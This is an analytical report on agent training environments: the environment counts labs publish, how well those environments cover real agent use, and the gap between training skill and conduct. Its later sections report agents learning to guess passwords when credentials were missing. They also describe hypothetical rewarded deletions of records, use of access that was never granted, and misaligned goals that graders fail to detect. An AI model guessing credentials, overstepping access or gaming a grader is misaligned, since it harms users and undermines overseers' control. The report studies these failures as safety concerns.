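| A task, with its own starting files and grader | 300 | Qwen and, apparently, MiniMax |
| A running copy of a task | 4,800, at 16 rollouts per task | MiniMax, when describing its servers |

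MiniMax's *M2.1* (2026), a post about the model before M2.5, uses "environment" in both of the last two senses. It reports more than 100,000 environments from GitHub, each with an issue, code and tests, and describes servers that can run tens of thousands of environments at once.

Formal definitions of an environment lead to different counts. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) defines an environment as ⟨S, A, P⟩: the possible states, the available actions, and the rule for what each action does. The reward belongs to the task, so one environment can support any number of tasks, and the office suite counts as one environment. Li and colleagues include the reward function R in the environment. On a strict reading of their definition, the suite counts as 300 environments, because each of its 300 graders is a different reward function.

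Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by scheduling training in environment-task pairs and reporting both totals. They used a pool of 2,550 tasks in 51 environments.

### The totals side by side

Two more model reports from early 2026 give counts for coding. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI, reports more than 10,000 environments built from GitHub issues and their pull requests. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an earlier Xiaomi model, lists 90,000 coding tasks in a table laid out like DeepSeek's.

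| Producer and date | Number claimed | What it counts | Tasks | Applications, tools or repositories | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, December 2025 | 1,827 environments | a synthetic database with its tools | 4,417, out of 85,267 agent tasks | 15 tools in the one printed example | a breakdown by type and one full task |
| MiniMax M2.1, January 2026 | over 100,000 environments | a GitHub issue with code and tests | about the same | more than 10 programming languages | a description of the method |
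| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, January 2026 | 90,000 coding tasks | tasks | 90,000 | not given | a description of the method |
| MiniMax M2.5, February 2026 | over 200,000 environments | apparently the same as for M2.1 | about the same | more than 10 languages | a description of the method |
| *GLM-5*, February 2026 | over 10,000 environments | apparently a GitHub issue with runnable code | about the same | thousands of repositories, 9 languages | a description of the method |
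| Qwen (Chen and colleagues), February 2026 | 807,693 environments | a pull request with its container and grader | 807,693 | 52,960 repositories | the method and test results |
| Agent World Model, February 2026 | 1,000 environments | an invented application with its database | 10,000 | 35 tools per environment | the method and a trained model |
| NVIDIA, June 2026 | 55 environments | a kind of task with its data and grader | 2 million | not given | tasks and grading code |
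| Prime Intellect, June 2026 | over 2,500 environments | a package of tasks, harness and grader | not given | not given | the packages |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, October 2026 | "thousands" of general environments | a workspace of files with software tools | not given | not given | about 7,000 released tasks, mostly from other domains |
| LegoEnv, November 2026 | 5,465 environments | a task | 5,465 | 223 applications | the method and test results |

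The table omits reports about private purchases. OpenAI reportedly bought hundreds of website replicas. Because that figure counts sites, the closest figure in the table is LegoEnv's 223 applications. Comparing OpenAI's figure with MiniMax's 200,000 doesn't show which company has more.

People can also repeat a number without checking it. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview*, a page for developers, repeats the figure of 200,000 but lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

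### Why the totals do not rank the producers

Going by the headline figures, MiniMax is far ahead of DeepSeek, and NVIDIA comes last. Applying the same rule to all three changes the order:

| Counting rule | NVIDIA | DeepSeek | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of task | 55 | at least 4 | about 5, for coding |
| An application or database | unknown | 1,827, for general tasks | unknown |
| A task | 2 million | 85,267 | perhaps 200,000 |

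NVIDIA has the highest figure in both rows that are complete for every producer, but that doesn't mean its collection is the best. NVIDIA's total combines several releases, while DeepSeek's covers the training of one model. Many of NVIDIA's tasks need a single answer, whereas repairing a repository can take dozens of steps. The figures in the first row also depend on how finely each producer divides its work.

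Coding allows the fairest comparison because several laboratories count roughly the same thing, one change to a real repository with a container and tests. The counts are more than 10,000 for GLM-5, 24,667 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 90,000 for MiMo-V2-Flash, about 200,000 for M2.5, and 807,693 for Qwen. The difference of up to 80 times is real, although the laboratories apply different standards when deciding which tasks to keep.

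Larger task collections do not reliably correspond to better models. Qwen's collection has 33 times as many coding tasks as DeepSeek used for V3.2, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 73.1% reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. MiniMax reached 80.2% with a quarter as many tasks as Qwen. The models and harnesses differ, so these scores do not measure the value of extra tasks. Qwen may also have trained on far fewer tasks than it built. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues first removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model, and they do not report how many remained.

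### Measuring growth

Yang and colleagues write that training pools have expanded from tens to thousands of environments. They compare different systems, so part of that increase could come from a change in how researchers define an environment. Counts published over time by one producer are better evidence of growth, provided the definition stays the same.

MiniMax's published count doubled from 100,000 in January 2026 to 200,000 in February. The real growth may be smaller, because MiniMax may have widened its definition. The later figure covers work "far beyond bug-fixing", including designing systems from scratch. MiniMax can also make several tasks from one pull request, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*.

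Before Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had about 40 environments and 1 million tasks. That release doubled the tasks but increased the environments by only 38%, so the average number of tasks per environment rose. NVIDIA's release notes count benchmarks as well as environments, so comparing their totals with these figures would greatly exaggerate the growth.

Xiaomi's figures cannot show growth because its two reports count different things. Xiaomi counted 90,000 coding tasks in its January report, and "thousands" of general environments and about 7,000 released tasks in its October report. A chart combining these figures would show a sharp drop, even though Xiaomi describes the later training as broader.

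### Figures that would allow a comparison

Five figures would be more informative than a total number of environments.

- The number of distinct applications. It should count a copied email program once, however many tasks use it. LegoEnv's figure of 223 is a good model, especially since its developers also report how much of the use falls on the most popular ones.
- The number of distinct tools. A command line in 200,000 containers is one tool. Agent World Model's environments have about 35,000 tools in total, but many presumably do the same job under different names, such as creating a record.
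- The number of task families, meaning groups of tasks that differ only in their details, such as those Turing makes from one template. MiniMax writes several versions of each office request, some more specific than others, and these also belong to one family.
- Task length, in tool calls or tokens. According to the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report*, NVIDIA worked with vendors on search tasks that take 50 to 100 searches each. A mathematics question may take one call to Python.
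- The share of training rollouts from each kind of task.

The last figure matters because a collection shows what a model could have practised, and the rollouts show what it did practise. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a way to write this down. It counts distinct tasks (D_T), distinct environments (D_E) and the average number of rollouts for each pair of a task and an environment (D_τ). If Ω is the set of pairs the model actually practised, then

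total rollouts = |Ω| × D_τ

DeepSeek published D_T and D_E for its general tasks but not D_τ. The general tasks make up 8% of its general and search tasks combined. If DeepSeek went through the general tasks ten times and the search tasks once, with the same group size, the general tasks would supply 47% of the rollouts (44,170 of every 94,445). The published list is compatible with a rollout share of either 8% or 47%.

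Rollouts also vary in length. *MiMo-V2.6* reports a 90-fold difference in the average number of tokens the model generated per rollout across 25 sources of training tasks. If the shortest and longest sources supplied equal numbers of rollouts, the longest would produce almost 99% of their combined tokens. Laboratories should therefore publish each source's average rollout length alongside its share of rollouts.

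Publishing shares should take little extra work. Xiaomi's system sets a target for how many groups of rollouts each source contributes to a training step, so the company already has the numbers. Task families would be harder to report, because laboratories would have to agree on when two tasks are similar enough to count as one. Li and colleagues found that researchers have good methods for checking whether environments are correct, but have worked much less on measuring their diversity and realism.

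### What the collections contain

Coding, web search and command-line tasks are plentiful. Nearly every laboratory in the table reports coding tasks. DeepSeek has more than 50,000 search tasks, and MiniMax, Zhipu, Xiaomi and NVIDIA train agents to use the command line. These tasks draw on public material, and programs can usually check the results.

The tools are much less varied than the tasks. About 95% of the tasks DeepSeek lists use web search, ordinary coding tools or a Python notebook. The coding collections of MiniMax and Qwen cover many programming languages and repositories, but agents use mostly the same few tools throughout.

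Training on office and finance work is growing, though few producers give counts for it. *GLM-5* describes an environment for making slides, in which the agent writes a web page and the grader renders it and checks the layout. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* has separate tracks for office documents, finance and spreadsheets, and slides. For the office track, MiniMax starts from public lists of occupations and divides them by industry and region. For finance, it runs real financial tools and then writes questions that their output answers. Much of this material is worked examples from stronger models, so it is evidence of a wider range of training but not necessarily of more reinforcement learning.

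Xiaomi gives the clearest sign of a shift. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that general professional tasks supplied 28.5% of the tokens in the worked examples for a small open model, close to coding's 29.9%. Visual design supplied 27.4% and computer security 14.2%. The reinforcement-learning tasks that Xiaomi released lean more towards code, with about 3,000 for coding, 2,000 for web design, 1,000 for security and 1,000 for office work. Xiaomi also used about 1,000 music-composition tasks.

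Research on office environments is expanding too. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) cites three papers from October 2026 alone on generating environments for office work: CoworkEnv, Cowork-Gym and WorkRover.

The environments rarely include work with other people. Li and colleagues found existing environments poorly suited to several agents working together. In January 2026, MiniMax was still building a simulated user who makes vague requests and changes them midway, and was still looking for ways to generate tasks that take hours or days.

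Software that an agent operates through a screen is also rare in the published totals. DeepSeek's list has no category for it, and NVIDIA's library gained desktop software only in version 0.5.0. Anthropic and OpenAI both train agents to use computers this way, so its rarity in public collections may be due more to which companies publish than to how much laboratories train on it.

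## How much of the real use of agents the environments span

The published collections consist mostly of coding, search and command-line tasks. How well these prepare agents depends on what people ask them to do. Coverage is the share of real sessions that closely resemble something in the model's training, where a session runs from the user's first request to the agent's last reply. No laboratory appears to have published this figure. Calculating it would require a list of training environments and records of use, and the laboratories with the most users keep their environment lists private.

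### What counts as a close match

Suppose an agent has practised paying approved invoices by calling tools in a replica of the accounting program QuickBooks. A user then asks it to pay a company's real invoices by operating QuickBooks through its on-screen interface.

| Measure | Does the session match the training? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same application | yes | both use QuickBooks |
| Same tools | no | the agent now has a mouse and keyboard |
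| Same kind of task | yes | both involve paying approved invoices |
| Same consequences | no | real money leaves a bank account |

A laboratory could count this session as covered or uncovered, so a coverage figure means little without its measure.

Even the same task can put different demands on an agent. Anthropic (2026) compared its products in the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models. When people wrote a blog post or article in its chat product or in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session had a single human prompt. An agent trained only on single prompts would have practised writing the article but not revising it repeatedly in response to the user.

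The best study of breadth covers benchmarks rather than training environments. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They calculated

coverage = categories with at least one matching task ÷ all categories

The benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains (13 of 23 job families, such as legal work) but 85.4% of skills (35 of 41 work activities, such as getting information). Both percentages are generous, because a single task is enough to count a whole category as covered.

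The study also shows that larger benchmarks do not necessarily cover more domains. The 2,294 bug fixes in SWE-bench covered 13.0% of domains, while the 220 professional assignments in GDPval covered 47.8%. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) draws on 287 occupations that use computers and calculates the share of employment that its tasks represent, which gives more weight to common jobs.

### What people ask agents to do

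Anthropic has published three large samples of agent use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers Claude Code, and *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers office work.

| Sample | Period | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents | late 2025 to early 2026 | software engineering, nearly 50%; no other field above a few percent |
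| About 400,000 Claude Code sessions | October 2025 to April 2026 | writing, fixing or testing code, 56%; operating software, 17%; planning or exploring, 14%; analysis or prose, 13% |
| 1.2 million Cowork sessions | May 2026 | business operations, 33.4%; content creation, 16.4%; software development, 8.7% |

The first sample probably overstates coding's share of jobs, because repairing software takes many calls. If a coding job took 40 calls and any other job took 10, coding could make up half the calls but only a fifth of the jobs. The Cowork figures depend on Anthropic's categories, which did not include finance, marketing or human resources. This probably helps explain why "business operations" is so large.

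OpenAI's data show a similar mixture. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that software tasks were the most common use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, among individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, of whom about 20% were knowledge workers rather than developers.

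Agent use is growing faster outside software development than in it. OpenAI reports that the number of weekly Codex users at businesses has grown 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales since February, compared with fivefold in engineering. Legal use started from a low base, and in June the average legal worker at the organisations that Johnston and colleagues studied still produced only 1.9% of their AI output with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT.

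### Where training and use overlap

These samples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, while most published training inventories come from other developers. Comparing the two can therefore show which kinds of work the known collections include, but not how much any particular model's training covers.

| Kind of work | Evidence of use | Published training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing code | 26% of Claude Code sessions | 24,667 for DeepSeek-V3.2; most of Qwen's 807,693 tasks start from a reported issue |
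| Operating software | 17% of Claude Code sessions | command-line tasks from MiniMax, NVIDIA and others |
| Research | 6.4% of Cowork sessions | 50,275 search tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Business operations | 33.4% of Cowork sessions | 5,465 in LegoEnv; about 1,000 office tasks released by Xiaomi |
| Legal and compliance work | 1.3% of Cowork sessions | 1,749 from Harvey in NVIDIA's library |
| Meetings | 1.8% of Cowork sessions | no separate count |

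Coding environments match real use most closely, although a collection of only bug fixes would resemble about a quarter of Claude Code sessions. Office work has the largest known mismatch. Business operations and content creation make up half of Cowork sessions, but 5% of the agent tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 came from the general category, the only one that could include such work. Private purchases of environments may fill much of this gap.

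A category of work does not need the same share of training as it has of real use. An agent may need thousands of attempts to learn a rare, difficult job and none to learn a common, easy one. A category's small share of training is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than its absence.

The gaps are larger when tasks are compared with employment instead of use. Only 1.4% of the benchmark examples that Wang and colleagues mapped involve management, although they classify 88% of management work as digital. They classify 70% of legal work as digital, but 0.3% of the examples involve it. Benchmarks are most plentiful for computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 7.6% of US employment.

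Current use of agents does not follow employment either. In a survey of Claude users, Anthropic found that 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. The shortage of management tasks in the environments therefore looks less serious when compared with current use. But people may avoid giving agents this work because agents do it badly, in which case usage records understate the demand.

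### The long tail

Many requests fall outside these broad categories, though each kind is rare. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 tools that developers had published for agents through MCP by February 2026. That count excludes tools that companies keep private.

Users also write their own procedures, and environment vendors cannot copy those that exist only inside one company. Codex lets users save instructions, such as a team's rules for a monthly report, as "skills". The share of weekly users who invoked any skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. These figures include skills that OpenAI supplies, but Johnston and colleagues found that custom skills contributed much of the growth.

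Ordinary chat use is also becoming less concentrated. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of use on Claude.ai in late 2025 to 19% in February 2026, according to The Decoder.

Combinations make the tail far longer. LegoEnv has 223 applications and puts up to six in an environment. The number of different sets of six is

C(223, 6) = 223! ÷ (6! × 217!) ≈ 160 billion

If each of LegoEnv's 5,465 environments used a different set of six applications, they would cover about one in every 29 million possible sets. Those sets would contain 81,975 pairs of applications, counting repeats, while only 24,753 different pairs are possible. In principle, a collection of this size could therefore include every pair while missing almost every set of six.

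Most of the 160 billion sets would never occur in a real job, so the number greatly overstates what an agent needs to learn. A better estimate starts from records of use. The Good–Turing estimate, which the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

chance of something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total observations

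Suppose a laboratory logs 10,000 sessions, and 400 of them use a combination of tools that appears in no other session. The chance that the next session uses a new combination is about 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%. This estimate treats the next session like a logged session chosen at random and moved to the end of the log. That session's combination would be new only if no other session shared it, which is true of 400 in 10,000.

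A laboratory that built an environment for every combination in this log would therefore still miss about 4% of the sessions that followed. The estimate assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, but it often changes. Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so a log from May would be a poor guide to April. The estimate also does not measure how much a new combination matters, since swapping one calendar program for another may make no difference to the agent.

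Even if training covered 99.9% of a billion sessions, a million sessions would fall outside it. These figures are illustrative, as no laboratory has published the numbers needed for a real estimate.

### Whether agents need an exact match

An agent may not need to practise a particular combination of operations if it has learned each one. LegoEnv's training tasks involve 110 kinds of operation, such as creating an invoice or posting a message. An agent that can do each of these, read instructions and check its work could handle many combinations it has never practised. LegoEnv's supervised training improved performance in unfamiliar applications, which is good evidence for this view. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should overlap and draw on common skills.

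This argument is strongest when the gaps in training are random. If a collection happens to include one customer database but not another, practice with the first should help with the second. The argument is weaker when developers repeatedly leave out the same feature, because adding more environments built the same way does not fill the gap.

The need to grade tasks creates one such gap. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories focus heavily on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks favour work with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. Filtering tasks by pass rate can also create a gap. It removes broken tasks, but if a laboratory discards every task the model never solves, as DeepSeek did with V3.2's general tasks, the agent never practises recognising that a request is impossible.

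Generated tasks can also reflect a model's assumptions about work. When Jiang and colleagues had a model invent 3,471 required or forbidden actions, instead of taking them from descriptions of real workflows, the mix changed sharply:

| Action | From real workflows | Invented by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Create a record | 51 | 371 |
| Delete or archive a row | 11 | 332 |
| Reply to or update a helpdesk request | 302 | 34 |

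A developer who generated ten times as many tasks in this way would still have too few helpdesk requests.

People also change what they ask for as models improve. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. By kind of task, a collection of only bug fixes would have matched a third of sessions in October but less than a fifth in April. Requests are also getting longer. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that 25.6% of individual Codex users made at least one request in May that would take a person more than eight hours, up from 2.1% in December. A model produced both estimates, and they count users rather than requests, so most requests may still be short.

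Real use also includes actions that cannot be undone, such as emailing a customer, whereas an environment returns to its starting data after each rollout. Anthropic classified 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible. The share of sessions with an irreversible action could be much higher. If each session had 40 calls, and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 27% of sessions would include at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, which would lower that figure, but Anthropic cannot check because it cannot link its customers' calls into sessions.

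The same sample includes agents that retrieve patients' medical records, trade cryptocurrency and move reactive chemicals in laboratories. Some of these may be simulations, since Anthropic cannot always tell a test from real use.

Other people make real sessions less predictable. A colleague can change a file halfway through the job or give conflicting instructions. An attacker can study an agent for situations its developers missed and create them deliberately, so situations that almost never arise by accident may still occur often. NVIDIA's safety training includes hidden instructions like those an attacker might plant, but attackers can invent new ones.

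Broad training therefore prepares agents well for the huge number of possible combinations of applications, but much less well for impossible requests, irreversible actions and deliberate attacks, which a developer has to include in training on purpose.

### Skill and conduct

An environment can train an agent's skill at completing a task without testing its conduct along the way. Conduct includes which side effects the agent causes, whether it respects limits on its access and when it stops to ask.

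Suppose an agent is trained to pay an invoice, and the grader checks only whether the payment went through. In one rollout, the agent just pays the invoice. In another, it also deletes a supplier's record that it mistakes for a duplicate. Both rollouts receive a reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. If the deletion made the payment easier, training would gradually make it more common. The agent would have trained on the application, tools and task, but nothing in training would have discouraged the deletion.

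Stopping is a particular problem for graders that reward only completion. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons it stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code. The most common were:

- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to request missing credentials or access (12%)
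- to get approval before acting (11%)

In an environment without a simulated user to reply, an agent that stopped for any of these reasons would usually score 0, while one that guessed correctly would score 1. Anthropic's faulty computer-use environments scored agents this way when credentials were missing, and the agents learned to guess passwords, which is the wrong response to a situation that is common in real use.

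Developers can train good conduct if they reward it. Anthropic trains Claude to request clarification when a task is ambiguous, and in Claude Code it requests clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This difference does not show that the requests come at the right moments. Without such rewards, conduct can get worse, as when two LegoEnv models became less likely to decline unnecessary tool calls.

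Coverage of conduct can therefore be much lower than coverage of tasks. Suppose 90% of sessions match a training environment, but only 30% of those match one whose grader checks for side effects. Training would then cover side effects for only 27% of all sessions. A laboratory could calculate the real figure by recording what each grader checks.

An agent's conduct matters more as people supervise it less closely. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching. But an interruption may come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

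### Rare situations and unwanted goals

Gaps in coverage could hide more serious failures, because different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training. An agent that reliably completes its tasks might be following the user's wishes, seeking a high score or trying to finish by any means. These goals lead to different actions only in some situations, such as when the agent could finish a job by using access it was not given. If training never includes such a situation, developers cannot tell from the scores which goal the agent has learned. If the situation is also rare in use, ordinary testing will probably miss it. A capable agent could then use the skills it gained in training to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

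The data on use support this argument's claim that agents will meet situations unlike their training, but they do not show that agents will then pursue a harmful goal. Most failures in unfamiliar settings are probably ordinary mistakes, like the small model's reliance on BabyAI's list of valid actions.

Anthropic's experiment with 80 vulnerable environments showed that bad conduct can spread well beyond the tasks that rewarded it. Good conduct might spread too, which is a reason for laboratories to train models directly on honesty and harmlessness.

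How much the rare situations matter depends on how much more dangerous they are than familiar ones. For N sessions,

expected serious incidents = N × u × h + N × (1 − u) × k

where u is the share of sessions outside coverage, h is the chance of a serious incident in one of those sessions, and k is the chance in a covered session. Take a billion sessions with 0.1% outside coverage. If one in 10,000 of the uncovered sessions led to a serious incident, there would be 100. The covered sessions would add about another 100 even if their rate were only one in 10 million. With these made-up numbers, rare situations cause most of the incidents only if they are more than about 1,000 times as dangerous per session.

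The case for focusing on rare situations is therefore strongest if they include unusual opportunities to do harm, or if attackers can create them at will. It is weaker if graders regularly reward bad conduct in familiar settings, because nearly all use happens there. The results of Anthropic's computer-use audit suggest that familiar settings deserve at least as much attention as rare ones.

Random testing is a poor way to find either kind of failure. If a laboratory tests 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no serious incident, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion sessions would include about 300,000 incidents. To find rarer failures, a laboratory has to create dangerous situations deliberately, for example by giving an agent an impossible task and access it should not use.
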